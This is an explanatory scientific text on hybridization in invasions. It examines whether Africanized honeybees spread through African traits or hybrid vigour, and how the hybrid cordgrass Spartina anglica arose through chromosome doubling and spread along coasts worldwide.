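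Queen replacement may further favour African ancestry. When a colony replaces its queen, the workers raise several candidates, which fight until one is left. In colonies with both African and European fathers, the first queen to emerge had an African father 70% of the time, and queens with African fathers were five times as likely to survive the fighting. These figures come from simplified colonies with only two paternal lines, in which researchers told the queens apart by body colour, so they may not apply to ordinary hives.

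African swarms sometimes take over European colonies, which biologists call nest usurpation. Kempff Mercado described how a queen with a handful of workers would settle beside a hive for several days, then enter it and replace the resident queen. The estimated share of European colonies taken over each year is 5% in Venezuela, 10% to 25% in southern Arizona, and from none to 40% in different parts of Mexico. Colonies without a queen, or with a caged one, are especially vulnerable. Usurpation must speed the replacement of European bees where it is common, but its frequency varies too much from place to place to explain that replacement in general.

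Tolerance of *Varroa*, a parasitic mite from Asia that devastates European colonies, helped Africanized bees mainly in the later stages of their spread. The mite reached South America only in the 1970s, when the bees had already occupied much of the continent. In Texas, mites had killed much of the wild European population around the time that Africanized bees arrived, so it is hard to tell how much of the replacement the Africanized bees caused. It is also unclear why the bees tolerate the mite. Moore and colleagues cite a Brazilian experiment in which African bees were eight times as good as Italian bees at grooming off mites, but in a Mexican experiment African bees removed 11% of mites and European bees removed 8%. African bees also clear infested brood from the nest more efficiently, and their shorter development leaves the mites less time to breed.

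### Stinging

The bees became notorious for their defensiveness, which Kerr thought was a product of selection by people. Honey hunters in Africa burned colonies and ate the brood, so the fiercest colonies survived, while European beekeepers spent centuries choosing gentle bees. The Polish researcher Jerzy Woyke provoked colonies in Brazil and timed their response, and Kempff Mercado reproduces Woyke's averages.

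| Measure | Italian bees | African bees | Hybrids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds until the first sting | 19.3 | 2.9 | 9.0 |
| Stings in the experimenter's gloves | 0.0 | 39.3 | 1.4 |
| Distance the bees gave chase (metres) | 28.8 | 170.3 | 31.4 |
| Seconds until the colony calmed down | 149 | 1,801 | 243 |

Woyke's hybrids were quick to sting, but on the other three measures they were much closer to the Italian bees than to the African ones. In later experiments, however, colonies from European queens and African drones were as defensive as African colonies. Colonies from the reverse cross were less defensive, though still more so than European ones. Kempff Mercado doesn't record which way Woyke's hybrids were crossed or how many colonies Woyke tested, so the two results may not conflict.

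Later experiments reviewed by Moore and colleagues give a better idea of the typical difference. Africanized colonies sting 4 to 10 times as often as European ones when provoked in the same way, and 10 to 30 times as many bees give chase. Up to half of an Africanized colony's workers may join an attack, compared with about a tenth in a European colony.

This defensive stinging probably did not drive the invasion. Bees defend established nests, whereas the invasion advances through swarms, which have no nest to defend and are often docile. Caron found the first Panamanian swarm gentle to handle. Stinging also doesn't produce more swarms or drones. It could have helped indirectly, by protecting nests from predators or by driving beekeepers to give up their European colonies, but neither effect seems necessary to explain the spread.

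By the early 2000s, stinging incidents had killed more than 1,000 people and tens of thousands of domestic animals. Politics may have worsened the bees' reputation. Kerr criticized the military government that took power in Brazil in 1964, and Morse writes that the regime publicized every stinging incident, including attacks by wasps, to discredit him. Morse also traces the name "killer bees" in the American press to Time's 1965 article, which he describes as a summary of a military press release. But the article's text doesn't contain the phrase, and the people it quotes by name are beekeepers, one of them a Jesuit priest who had ordered his own eight African queens destroyed.

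### Attempts to stop the bees

In the early years, many people expected the African bees to be absorbed into the much larger European population. Brazil imported and released thousands of European queens to speed this up. The effort failed, and the bees moving north still behaved like African bees. An Australian official, D. F. Langridge, considered a permanent barrier of insecticide across Panama. Kempff Mercado reported this idea with a question mark.

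Mexico began a national control programme in 1984, two years before it detected Africanized bees. In 1986 and 1987 the Mexican and US governments hung thousands of cardboard boxes as traps in a belt from the Pacific to the Gulf of Mexico. Morse and his students, who were catching swarms in southern Mexico in 1987, saw many fly straight over the bait hives. Some government employees killed the swarms they caught, while others used them to stock hives. By 1993 the bees had turned up throughout Mexico.

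If the population could grow 16-fold in a year, trappers would have had to destroy about 94% of its colonies every year just to keep it level. Many colonies were in hollow trees and other places where nobody would find them.

Replacing queens works better, but only in managed hives. A beekeeper who regularly installs a new European queen can keep a colony largely European, although the colony is more exposed to usurpation during the few days the new queen usually spends in a cage. In San Diego County, Kono and Kohn found African maternal DNA in 7 of 10 wild colonies, where no one replaces the queens, and in 3 of 24 managed hives, all three started from captured swarms.

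### How beekeepers adapted

The bees severely harmed beekeeping at first. In the Santa Cruz district of Bolivia, the number of hives fell from 5,000 before the bees came to about 1,000 some five years later, and the price of honey tripled. Caron writes that the number of managed colonies and the honey harvest fell in every country the bees colonized. Most hobbyists and many commercial beekeepers gave up beekeeping.

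Those who stayed changed their methods. Kempff Mercado advised them to keep apiaries at least 200 metres from people and livestock, to space hives three metres apart so that one angry colony wouldn't rouse the next, and to work late in the day. Brazilian beekeepers adopted bigger smokers and white one-piece suits, and some bred from their calmer colonies. Stings remain a danger, and Pesquisa FAPESP (2025) describes a Brazilian antivenom that doctors tested at two hospitals between 2016 and 2018.

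Brazilian honey production rose from about 6,500 tonnes a year before the African bees arrived to 40,000 tonnes by the early 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994). Part of the increase came from beekeeping changing from a hobby into a business over those decades. But much of the growth was in northern Brazil, where European bees had never done well, and the new bees gave poor farmers free swarms to put in hives. Kerr had the productive tropical bee he wanted, but it was not gentle. When Bradbear asked him whether it would have been better if no honeybees had ever come to the Americas, he answered "Definitely yes", because Brazil could then have exported the honey of its native stingless bees.

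## Is the Africanized honeybee a hybrid success or an African takeover?

The Africanized honeybee is a hybrid by ancestry, but that doesn't explain why it spread. One explanation is an African takeover, in which Kerr's African bees succeeded because of traits they already had, such as frequent swarming, and picked up some European genes as they spread. The other is that hybridization produced a bee better suited to the Americas than either parent.

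The two explanations predict different patterns of inheritance. Most of a bee's genes are in its nuclear DNA, but a small set is in its mitochondrial DNA, which passes only from mother to offspring and so traces lines of queens. If African colonies founded the new populations, nearly all wild colonies should carry African mitochondrial DNA. If African drones instead converted the resident European colonies, many should still carry European mitochondrial DNA. In the nuclear DNA, a takeover should leave a small and shrinking share of European ancestry wherever African bees do well, whereas a hybrid success should leave the same useful European genes common across the whole range. Hybrids should also outperform pure African bees if mixing caused the invasion, but they need not if mixing was incidental.

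Mitochondrial DNA can be misleading because it is inherited only through the maternal line. If an African queen, her daughter and her granddaughter all mate with European drones, the great-granddaughter has African mitochondrial DNA, but only about an eighth of her nuclear ancestry is African. African maternal lines are therefore good evidence of who founded the colonies, but researchers can infer little from them about how much mixing followed.

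### The dispute over maternal lines

Many biologists at first assumed that the advancing population was a hybrid swarm, in which hybrids of different generations, with varying proportions of European and African ancestry, interbreed. Beekeepers' European queens were mating with African drones, and swarms from the resulting colonies often escaped. If those swarms made up the front, most bees there should have carried European mitochondrial DNA.

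In *Neotropical Africanized honey bees have African mitochondrial DNA*, Smith, Taylor and Brown (1989) examined 62 samples from Brazil, Venezuela and Mexico and found that 97% had mitochondrial DNA of the *scutellata* type. Hall and Muralidharan published similar evidence in the same volume of *Nature*. The Africanized bees had evidently spread through swarms led by queens of African descent, while swarms that escaped from apiaries of European bees had contributed little.

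Other researchers questioned how much this proved. People had earlier brought bees from Spain and North Africa to the Americas, and some of these bees also carry African-type mitochondrial DNA, which the early tests could not distinguish from that of *scutellata*. A more precise test later confirmed that most of the maternal lines came from southern Africa. An objection that was harder to answer was that European bees had few wild colonies in the tropics, so African lines might dominate there simply because there were more of them.

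Argentina offered a fairer comparison because its climate runs from subtropical to temperate, and the zone in between should suit both kinds of bee. In their 2004 review, Schneider and colleagues report that African mitochondrial DNA occurred in 88% of wild colonies in the north, 71% in the transition zone and 15% in the south, which the researchers had assumed was free of African bees. A quarter of the colonies in the transition zone had African bodies with European mitochondrial DNA, or the reverse, a sign of repeated crossing.

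Mexico's Yucatán Peninsula offers a more direct test of the argument about numbers, because it had one of the densest concentrations of European apiaries in the world. Before African bees arrived in 1985 or 1986, about 90% of the mitochondrial DNA there was eastern European. By 1998, none of the wild colonies sampled had that type, and 87% had African mitochondrial DNA. The African share in managed hives was 61%. At most, the large resident population slowed the replacement of European maternal lines.

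Nuclear markers showed a similar pattern in the tropics. European ancestry was low, came mostly from western European bees, and declined as wild populations aged. Schneider and colleagues concluded that the invaders had remained "essentially African" in how they nested, swarmed and foraged.

### Hybrid fitness

The decline of European ancestry could have several causes. African colonies reproduce faster, and African migrants keep arriving from behind the front. Hybrids might also be less fit than African bees. In 1993, Harrison and Hall found that hybrid workers had low metabolic rates in flight, rather than rates halfway between those of the parents, which is the opposite of heterosis. A flying bee's metabolic rate probably reflects the power of its flight muscles, so hybrid workers might forage less effectively than African ones.

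The experiment had two weaknesses. The workers had grown up in different colonies, which can affect metabolism, and African workers might have flown harder in the test chamber because they were more defensive. Harrison, Taylor and Hall (2005), in *The Flight Physiology of Reproductives of Africanized, European, and Hybrid Honeybees*, avoided the second weakness by using queens and drones, which don't defend the nest. They raised the queens from the egg in shared colonies in northern Mexico, then measured how much carbon dioxide each bee produced during a minute of hovering.

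Harrison and colleagues found that, per gram of body weight, African queens had a metabolic rate 37% higher than European queens, and African drones had one 50% higher than European drones. Hybrid queens mostly had lower rates than African queens. Those with half or seven-eighths African ancestry had rates significantly below those of African queens and not significantly above those of European queens. When the team compared rates per bee instead, hybrid queens generally looked intermediate. Each group had only 5 to 14 queens, and the researchers called for a larger study.

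Hybrid drones were also intermediate, but this is limited evidence against poor hybrid performance. A drone develops from an unfertilized egg and has only one set of chromosomes, so it never carries both an African and a European version of the same gene. Any harm from having both versions would appear only in queens and workers.

Another test measured differences between left and right wings, which tend to be larger when development goes wrong. In *The Influence of Hybridization Between African and European Honeybees*, Schneider, Leamy and colleagues (2003) raised hybrid and parental workers in common hives and compared their wings. The hybrids' wings were no more lopsided than those of both parent types.

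It is therefore unsettled whether hybrids are unfit, but these experiments also don't support the idea that hybrids outperform African bees. They measured wing symmetry and a minute of hovering, while the invasion depends most on how many swarms a colony produces and how many of them survive.

### What happened in south Texas

Researchers at the Welder Wildlife Refuge in south Texas began sampling wild colonies in 1991, before African bees arrived, and followed the same population through the invasion. *Africanization of a feral honey bee (Apis mellifera) population in South Texas* (Rangel, Giresi and colleagues, 2016) combines samples from 2013 with the earlier counts. The table gives the maternal origin of colonies living in tree cavities. The Egyptian type comes from bees imported before the invasion.

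| Year | Colonies | *scutellata* | Eastern European | Western European | Egyptian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 30 | 1 | 21 | 8 | 0 |
| 1995 | 79 | 15 | 42 | 10 | 12 |
| 1996 | 32 | 16 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| 1998 | 39 | 27 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 2001 | 61 | 49 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 2013 | 28 | 25 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Between 1995 and 1996, the African share of maternal lines rose from 19% to 50%, but the number of African colonies rose only from 15 to 16. The share increased because three-quarters of the other colonies disappeared, probably due to *Varroa* mites. African colonies then multiplied in the vacated space. This looks like a takeover that depended heavily on a parasite in its early stage.

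Nuclear DNA supports a different conclusion. In *Africanization in the United States*, Pinto, Rubink and colleagues (2005) compared 12 variable stretches of nuclear DNA in 335 workers, each from a different colony, and found that genes had flowed in both directions, through queens as well as drones. Within five years of the invasion, a thoroughly mixed population had replaced the European one, and from 1998 to 2001 the European contribution averaged 25% to 37%. Pinto and colleagues called the result a hybrid swarm, reviving the term that mitochondrial evidence had discredited in the tropics.

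By 2013, Rangel and colleagues found that the Texas bees' nuclear DNA matched that of a Brazilian reference population by about 91%. Brazilian bees are themselves part European, so this does not mean that the Texas bees were 91% African. If the reference bees were about 84% African, the estimate for Brazil as a whole, the Texas bees would be roughly 76% African (0.91 × 0.84). For the same reason, Pinto and colleagues' figures probably understate European ancestry.

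Rangel and colleagues suggest that the mixture is adaptive, since it had persisted for more than a decade and survived a severe drought in 2011. That is possible, but European genes with no effect on fitness would also persist for that long. The number of colonies doesn't help settle the question either, because the researchers had no pure African population nearby for comparison.

### The climatic limit

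One refuge isn't enough to tell whether the mixture in Texas is a stage in the takeover or its natural limit. In *Selection and hybridization shaped the rapid spread of African honey bee ancestry*, Calfee, Agra and colleagues (2020) investigated this by studying the places where the invasion has stalled on both continents. They netted bees at flowers along north-south routes through California and Argentina, sequenced 278 of them, and added 35 published Californian genomes, for a total of 313.

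African ancestry fell from 77% in northern Argentina to under 5% in the south of Buenos Aires Province, nearly 900 km away. In California it fell from 42% in the south to about zero at Davis, near Sacramento. Biologists call such a gradual change across space a cline. Earlier surveys found African mitochondrial DNA, which is inherited from the mother, in 65% of foraging bees in San Diego County, so estimates of African ancestry there based on this DNA alone were too high.

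To compare the two clines, Calfee and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, which can be written as

*A* = *M* / (1 + e^(*b*(*x* − *c*))).

Here *A* is the African share of a bee's ancestry, *x* is its distance from the equator in degrees of latitude, and *M* is the maximum share, set at 0.84 from the Brazilian estimate. The centre, *c*, is the distance at which the share has dropped to half of *M*, and *b* measures how steeply it drops. The centres were at 32.72°N and 32.26°S, so their distances from the equator differed by less than half a degree.

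The two clines sit at the same latitude, even though the northern bees had travelled more than five times as far from Rio Claro as the southern ones. If the clines only reflected how far the bees had spread, their latitudes would differ. African ancestry has probably reached a limit set by climate on both continents. Latitude predicted ancestry best, followed by average annual temperature. Winter cold is a plausible cause because hybrid bees from the tropics survive cold winters poorly, but measures of winter temperature fitted the data less well.

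Calfee and colleagues then fitted a separate cline, a curve showing how African ancestry declines southward, to each of about 542,000 positions in the South American bees' DNA. The average cline was 960 km wide. At that width, a position with 50% African ancestry at the centre of the cline would, 220 km further south, still have about 28%. Even the steepest cline was about 555 km wide, no steeper than chance could produce. They found no sign that a single gene of large effect stops African bees at the cold margin.

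The smooth cline also suggests that African ancestry gradually loses its advantage as the climate cools, and that bees of mixed ancestry may do best in the middle. If African ancestry became fatal beyond a certain frost line, selection would produce an abrupt change there. Wide clines could also form without selection, as bees drift and interbreed across a boundary. Calfee and colleagues rejected this explanation because African ancestry had advanced so fast in the tropics despite plenty of crossing, and does badly in the cold.

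Many genes of small effect probably limit the spread of African ancestry. The steepest ancestry clines were on all 16 chromosomes and were almost four times as common in the parts of the genome that recombine least as in those that recombine most. Where genes tend to be inherited together, selection against several slightly harmful ones acts on the whole block, making it harder for African ancestry to spread.

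The same evidence supports a takeover by African bees with many useful traits. If only a few African genes had driven the invasion, constant crossing with European bees at the front would have replaced most of the other African genes with European versions. But Calfee and colleagues found no position in the genome where African ancestry averaged less than 10% in California, at the far end of the invasion. African genes had arrived largely together, though diluted by European ancestry. The bees had also kept much of their genetic variation, which suggests that the front always contained many colonies.

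### Selection on African and European genes

Some genes did spread faster than the rest. African versions were unusually common in 13 regions of the genome on both continents, 11 of them clustered on chromosome 1. One of those 11 overlaps a stretch that other researchers have tentatively linked to removing brood infested with *Varroa* mites, but it contains many genes, so the link is only suggestive. None of the 13 regions overlaps the three main stretches of DNA associated with stinging, which fits the view that defensiveness did not drive the spread.

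The best evidence for a useful European contribution comes from Brazil. In *Genome-wide analysis of admixture and adaptation in the Africanized honeybee*, Nelson, Wallberg and colleagues (2017) sequenced 32 bees from across the country and estimated that their ancestry was 84% African and the rest western European. In a segment of 1.4 million DNA letters on chromosome 11, however, European DNA was much more common than elsewhere in the genome. The segment contains many genes, and earlier work had linked it to reproduction and to foraging by workers. Nelson and colleagues concluded that the European DNA there probably gave the bees an advantage.

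Calfee and colleagues found the same excess of European ancestry in Argentina using different bees and methods, so the excess is unlikely to be an error. But they found no matching shortage of African ancestry in California, and inferred that the European versions became common in South America after other bees had already left Brazil for the north. If so, this segment may have improved the southern bees but can't explain how the invasion reached the United States.

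No region of the genome had an excess of European ancestry on both continents, and Calfee and colleagues found "little evidence" that mixing itself had contributed broadly to the bees' success. Their test is better at finding a few strongly favoured genes than many weakly favoured ones, because weak selection across the genome can look like the background variation they corrected for. They also noticed that bees at the cool ends of the two clines were more similar to each other in which parts of their genomes were African than to bees living in between. Climate or beekeepers may have favoured the same European genes in both places.

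European genes also affect defensiveness. Researchers have linked 65 regions of the genome, containing 322 genes, to the defensive response of Africanized bees. They found that the response depended on particular combinations of African and European genetic variants, not only on the amount of African ancestry. Some crosses could therefore be fiercer than their African ancestors, but these findings don't establish that any are.

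### The gentle bees of Puerto Rico

Africanized bees are not inevitably aggressive. Early reports described those in Puerto Rico as highly aggressive, and the local government began a programme to eliminate aggressive hives. By 2006, researchers had found that bees on the island were far gentler than those on the mainland.

Rivera-Marchand, Oskay and Giray (2012), in *Gentle Africanized bees on an oceanic island*, found that every colony they sampled was African in its maternal line, so these were not European bees that had survived the invasion. They were close to the bee Kerr had wanted, because they behaved much like European bees in two tests of defence but were as small and as resistant to mites as other Africanized bees.

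The bees' genes are similarly mixed. *Genetic structure of the gentle Africanized honey bee population in Puerto Rico* reports that a marker near genes for defensiveness was significantly more European than the other markers, while one near genes for mite resistance was significantly less European. Genetti and Corbett-Detig (2025), in *Signals of Ancestry-Specific Selection in Gentle Africanized Honey Bees*, searched the whole genome for such patterns in 30 drones from Puerto Rico and 25 from an aggressive population in Mesoamerica.

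The Puerto Rican bees had about 65% European ancestry, and the Mesoamerican bees had 47%. Bees that are nearly half European can therefore still be aggressive, so overall ancestry doesn't reliably predict temperament. In Puerto Rico, selection appears to have favoured European ancestry in 14 regions of the genome and African ancestry in 7. One of the 14 contains a gene for a receptor that responds to serotonin, a chemical messenger that influences aggression in several animals. Another is next to a gene for part of a protein that works with this receptor. European ancestry had reached about 96% in both regions.

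These genes are good candidates, but neither has a proven effect on the bees' behaviour. Simulations of the island's history without selection produced about one false signal per genome, so if the simulated history was realistic, most of the 21 regions are probably not false signals of that kind. Genetti and Corbett-Detig caution that their evidence for selection is not definitive. An earlier search of the same bees' DNA, using a different method, found only one of the same regions. One region of European ancestry was nearly universal in both the Puerto Rican bees and the aggressive Mesoamerican bees, so it can't explain their difference in temperament.

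The removal of aggressive hives is an obvious explanation for the change, because it spared the gentler colonies. But the island also probably has fewer natural enemies than the mainland, which would reduce the benefit of a fierce defence, and the arriving bees crossed with a resident European population. There is no similar island where officials left the aggressive hives alone to use as a comparison. Puerto Rico therefore shows that Africanized bees can lose their aggression within about 12 years while keeping other African traits, but not how much of the change the removals caused.

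### Comparison with the African parent

Most descriptions of the Africanized bee as unusually aggressive compare it with European bees. Showing that hybridization produced a bee more aggressive than any parent also requires a comparison with *scutellata*, where the evidence is much weaker. In Woyke's stinging tests and the later ones, no cross was more defensive than the African colonies.

If "aggressive" means quick to spread, the comparison is less direct, but the invaders swarm rapidly and move readily, as *scutellata* already did in Africa. The invaders also don't seem to live at unusually high densities. Rangel and colleagues counted 5.4 wild colonies per square kilometre in Texas in 2013 and cite figures of 4 to 7 for Panama and 4.2 for Botswana, in southern Africa. Such counts depend heavily on habitat, so a modest difference between the invaders and their African ancestors could go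 undetected.

Africanized bees clearly have mixed ancestry, but they are a weak example of hybridization causing an invasion. In the tropics, African bees seem to have succeeded mainly because of their African traits. Mixing may have mattered more at the cool edges of the range, where European genes probably help bees survive the winter. It may also have given South American bees a useful segment of chromosome 11.

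African ancestry did not guarantee success everywhere, however. According to Rangel and colleagues, some *scutellata* genes reached the United States before 1990 but remained very rare until the main invasion arrived from the south. To find out what the European genes added, researchers would need to keep pure *scutellata* and Africanized colonies side by side, in both tropical and cooler parts of the Americas, and count the swarms that survive.

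## Common cordgrass: a new species formed by chromosome doubling

Kerr's African bees were good at spreading before they crossed with European ones. Common cordgrass (*Spartina anglica*), a grass that grows on tidal mud, is a better candidate for an invader created by hybridization, because neither of its parent species spread far in Britain, where it arose. It began as a sterile hybrid and became a fertile species when its chromosomes doubled. It now grows on coasts in Europe, Asia, Australasia and North America, even though its plants are genetically almost identical.

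### How doubling restores fertility

A hybrid between distant species is often sterile because its chromosomes can't pair properly when it makes eggs or pollen. When the cell divides, unpaired chromosomes end up on one side or the other at random. If each parent species has 30 kinds of chromosome and none of the hybrid's 60 can pair, an egg has an even chance of receiving exactly one copy of any given kind. Its chance of receiving exactly one copy of every kind is (1/2)^30, or about one in a billion. Nearly every egg lacks some kinds of chromosome and has two copies of others.

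Doubling can occur when a cell copies its chromosomes but fails to divide. If that cell gives rise to a flowering shoot, every chromosome in the shoot has an identical partner. The chromosomes can pair again, and the result is a fertile allopolyploid that breeds true and keeps its hybrid vigour. In the earlier example of harmful mutations, if the F1 had doubled its chromosomes, its descendants would all have kept its fitness of 1.00.

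Doubling also immediately isolates the new species from its parents. An egg of common cordgrass has about 61 chromosomes, 31 of them originally from smooth cordgrass (*Spartina alterniflora*), its American parent. If smooth cordgrass pollen fertilizes the egg, the offspring gets another 31. These 62 chromosomes can pair up, but the 30 from the other parent species have no partners, so the offspring is largely sterile. Gray and Benham's *Spartina anglica* (1990) reports that the botanist C. J. Marchant found backcrosses of this kind in southern England. But Ainouche, Baumel and Salmon's *Spartina anglica C. E. Hubbard* (2004) reports no evidence of genes passing between common cordgrass and its parents along the coasts of France and Spain.

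### Origin in Southampton Water

Smooth cordgrass reached Southampton Water, an estuary on England's south coast, in the early 19th century, probably in ships' ballast. Small cordgrass (*Spartina maritima*), a native species at the edge of its range, already grew there.

| Plant | Chromosomes | Fertile | First record in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small cordgrass | 60 | Yes | Native |
| Smooth cordgrass | 62 | Yes | 1816 to 1836, depending on the source |
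| *S. × townsendii*, the first hybrid | 62 | No | 1870 |
| Common cordgrass | 120 to 124, usually 122 | Yes | 1892 |

An egg with 31 chromosomes and a pollen grain with 30 should produce a hybrid with 61, and doubling should then give 122. Some counts differ slightly, probably because some plants gained or lost single chromosomes.

Botanists usually date the chromosome doubling to about 1890. Payet, Kabir and colleagues (2026), in *The saltmarsh cordgrass Spartina anglica has novel genomic features*, put it at about 1870, but that is when botanists first collected the sterile hybrid. The hybrid and the doubled species look so alike that they shared a scientific name until 1968. The hybrid is a perennial that spreads through rhizomes (underground stems), so it could survive without seed until a doubling happened. It still grows at Hythe, the likely site of the original cross, where it made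 up 82% of the plants sampled for *Persistence, dispersal and genetic evolution of recently formed Spartina homoploid hybrids* (2016).

By 1990, no experiment had reproduced either the cross or the doubling, so the evidence for this history comes from the plants themselves. In *The evolution of Spartina anglica*, Raybould, Gray and colleagues (1991) confirmed the parentage by showing that common cordgrass makes each parent's distinctive enzyme forms. Its chloroplast DNA matches that of smooth cordgrass, which was therefore probably the mother.

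### Spread and planting

The new species could spread by seed as well as by broken pieces of rhizome, and it moved quickly along the south coast. In Poole Harbour, Dorset, saltmarsh expanded from about 120 hectares in the late 19th century to more than 900 in the 1920s, according to Gardiner.

People then spread the grass much further, planting it to protect coasts and reclaim land because it traps sediment. Between 1924 and 1936 they shipped an estimated 175,000 plant fragments from Poole Harbour to more than 130 sites around the world. Chung-Hsin Chung reports in Gray and Benham's volume that 21 plants survived from a batch that reached China from Essex in 1963. Growers had multiplied them to 435,000 by the following year, and by 1980 plantations descended mainly from them covered 36,000 hectares. Planters did much of the spreading, so the area covered by this single genotype is weak evidence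 of how invasive the grass is.

In Britain, a survey published in 1967 recorded 12,205 hectares of cordgrass at 86 sites. K. Charman's update, in the same volume as Chung's report, gives 9,854 hectares at 111 sites. The area grew by 40% on the west coast but shrank by 11% on the south coast and 44% on the east. Part of the eastern decline may be an error. More than half of it comes from the Wash, a large bay where the first survey recorded 1,914 hectares from aerial photographs and a later one found 207. The plant's distribution in England has changed little since 1970, according to Natural England's *Spartina anglica and its management in estuarine Natura 2000 sites* (2016).

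Local populations often stayed small for years and then expanded suddenly. Common cordgrass arrived in the Conwy estuary in north Wales in the late 1940s, but one large mudflat there still looked bare in 1969. By 1972 the mudflat had scattered clumps of almost equal size, and few more appeared over the next six years. A single good year for seedlings probably produced nearly all of them. As in New Zealand, the hybridization happened too early to explain the delay, and the plants had little genetic variation for selection to act on.

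### Mudflats, wading birds and dieback

Common cordgrass turns open mud into dense, raised marsh. In Poole Harbour, up to 1.8 metres of sediment built up beneath it, and nearby channels deepened, presumably because the marsh had trapped so much sediment. The grass can also displace eelgrass and glasswort.

Its effect on birds is harder to establish. J. D. Goss-Custard and M. E. Moser, also writing in Gray and Benham's volume, studied dunlin, small wading birds whose winter numbers in Britain had almost halved since 1973–74. By all three measures of spread they used, dunlin declined fastest in the estuaries where cordgrass had spread most. The grass could plausibly be the cause, because dunlin feed almost continuously in winter while the tide is out, and the grass takes over the upper flats, which stay exposed longest.

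However, dunlin numbers didn't recover where the grass died back, and a change in the level of the shore could have affected both the grass and the birds. Better evidence comes from Lindisfarne, in north-east England, where dunlin returned to areas that people had cleared of cordgrass. Natural England still considered the causal link unproven in 2016.

The grass began to die back in some of its oldest marshes in the 1920s. By 1981, Holes Bay, part of Poole Harbour, had lost more than 60% of its 1924 marsh area, leaving 80 hectares. The usual explanation is that the grass damages its own habitat. It traps fine silt that drains poorly, so its roots sit in waterlogged soil with no oxygen, where toxic sulphides can accumulate. As the marshes eroded, they released their sediment, and the harbour's main channels became shallower again. By 1990 the grass showed little sign of returning, probably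 because most of the mud to seaward was too low or too unstable.

### An invader with almost no genetic variation

Raybould and colleagues found almost no genetic differences among British plants. Ainouche and colleagues describe DNA studies in Europe and Australia in which nearly every population consisted of one main genotype, identical to that of the sterile hybrid. They compared this genotype with both parents at 1,581 DNA fragments. In 93.5% of cases, it had the fragments expected from combining those of the parents, and only two fragments were new.

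This uniformity has several causes. Both parent species varied little where they met, so even repeated crosses would have produced much the same hybrid. Many populations also descend from a few founders, often planted ones. Each chromosome pairs with its identical copy rather than with its counterpart from the other parent, so sexual reproduction creates few new combinations.

Common cordgrass doesn't fit Ellstrand and Schierenbeck's prediction that invaders from mixed sources would be unusually variable. Transgressive segregation is also an unlikely explanation for its success, because the two parents' genes rarely recombine. The plant's considerable genetic variation lies within each individual, in the differences between the two parental genomes.

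Uniformity may make the species vulnerable to disease. *A Century of Evolution in Spartina anglica* (Gray, Marshall and Raybould, 1991) reports that ergot, a fungus that attacks grass flowers, infected 36% of flower heads in Poole Harbour in 1983 and more than 85% in 1988. The paper suggests that the lack of variation helped the fungus spread, though dense stands of a single species would also have contributed.

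### Hybrid vigour and empty mud

Chromosome doubling preserves whatever vigour the original cross produced. This fixed heterosis may help explain common cordgrass's success, but it can't alone explain why the plant has largely replaced the sterile hybrid at Arne Bay in Poole Harbour, where both once grew. The hybrid has the same gene versions and should have the same heterosis. Either doubling made the plants more vigorous, or common cordgrass replaced the hybrid because it could produce seed. In 1990, Gray and Benham noted that nobody had investigated the ecological effects of the larger cells, larger seeds and other features that often come with doubling in cordgrasses.

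Another explanation is that common cordgrass could live where few competitors could. It tolerates up to six hours under salt water per tide, which lets it grow further down the shore than most other flowering plants. Before it arrived, the only flowering plants on much of the mud between the perennial marsh grasses and the eelgrass were thinly scattered annual glassworts. The plant didn't need to adapt to many different habitats, which helps explain how one genotype could cover so much ground.

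Common cordgrass tolerates a fairly narrow range of conditions. Gray and colleagues could predict more than 90% of the variation in its upper and lower limits on the shore from the tidal range and a few other physical features of each estuary. But it occupies a wider range of habitats in Britain than either parent species.

### Flexible growth and gene activity

Plants with the same genes can also grow differently in different places. Experiments reviewed by Ainouche and colleagues indicate that this flexibility accounts for most of the variation in common cordgrass, but M. I. Hill's experiments on the Dee estuary, in Gray and Benham's volume, suggest that it doesn't account for all of it. After growing in the same greenhouse, plants from the upper marsh had flowering shoots that averaged 44.8 cm tall, compared with 38.9 cm for plants from the lower marsh. Transplants also did better in the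 part of the marsh they came from. These lasting differences could come from rare mutations, chromosome losses or changes in how the plants use their genes.

One such change is methylation, in which cells attach small chemical tags to DNA, often switching nearby genes off. Ainouche and colleagues detected 17 methylated sites in the sterile hybrid, of which 13 matched a parent and four had changed. Common cordgrass kept two of those four changes and had three new ones. These sites are a tiny sample of the genome, and the study doesn't connect any change in methylation to how the plants grow.

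The evidence that genes are switched off is clearer for the ribosomal genes, which cells need to make proteins. Kuderová, Húska and colleagues (2026), in *Nucleolar dominance arises in Spartina homoploid hybrids*, found that copies from small cordgrass typically make up more than half of these genes in both the sterile hybrid and common cordgrass. Yet they produced only about 1% of the ribosomal RNA in the hybrid and 8% in common cordgrass. The silenced copies were heavily methylated. Two plants from a single clone had lost all the small cordgrass copies and remained healthy, so even this very uniform species has begun to change.

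In *Gene and Transposable Element Expression Evolution Following Recent and Past Polyploidy Events*, Giraud, Lima and colleagues (2021) measured the activity of 42,423 groups of corresponding genes in common cordgrass, the two parent species and two sterile hybrids of those parents. The hybrids were the English one and *S. × neyrautii*, which arose in south-west France.

| Plant | Genes whose activity differs from the parents' average | Genes whose activity is outside the range of both parents |
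|---|---|---|
| English sterile hybrid | 48.1% | 14.9% |
| French sterile hybrid | 42.8% | 12.5% |
| Common cordgrass | 52.7% | 17.5% |

Most of the change evidently came with hybridization, but chromosome doubling also had an effect. The activity of 33.5% of the gene groups differed between common cordgrass and the English hybrid. Some genes involved in the response to salt were more active in common cordgrass, which might help it live on low mud.

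These results don't show that its gene activity is especially flexible. Giraud and colleagues sampled leaves from only two plants of each kind, after growing them all at one site for a month to remove the effects of different environments. To measure flexibility, they would have had to grow the same genotypes at several sites. The first column of the table also includes many genes whose activity matched one parent.

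### The genome and stress tolerance

In July 2026, Payet and colleagues published the first genome sequence of common cordgrass, from a plant in a Norfolk saltmarsh. They identified 91,935 genes and found 149 gene families that had expanded relative to related species. One family, which has doubled to ten members, encodes sucrose synthases, enzymes that help plants cope with flooding and low oxygen. Another, now with 18 members, encodes heat-shock proteins, which help other proteins keep their shape under stress. Five of the ten most active genes in the rhizomes belong to the heat-shock family.

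The leaves also contain high levels of compounds that protect cells from salt, including dimethylsulfoniopropionate (DMSP). Payet and colleagues traced part of the high DMSP production to a retrotransposon, a piece of DNA that can copy itself to new places in the genome. This retrotransposon sits beside a gene for one of the enzymes that make DMSP. When the researchers put a 55-letter stretch of it in front of a test gene in tobacco-like plants, the gene's activity rose by more than 50%.

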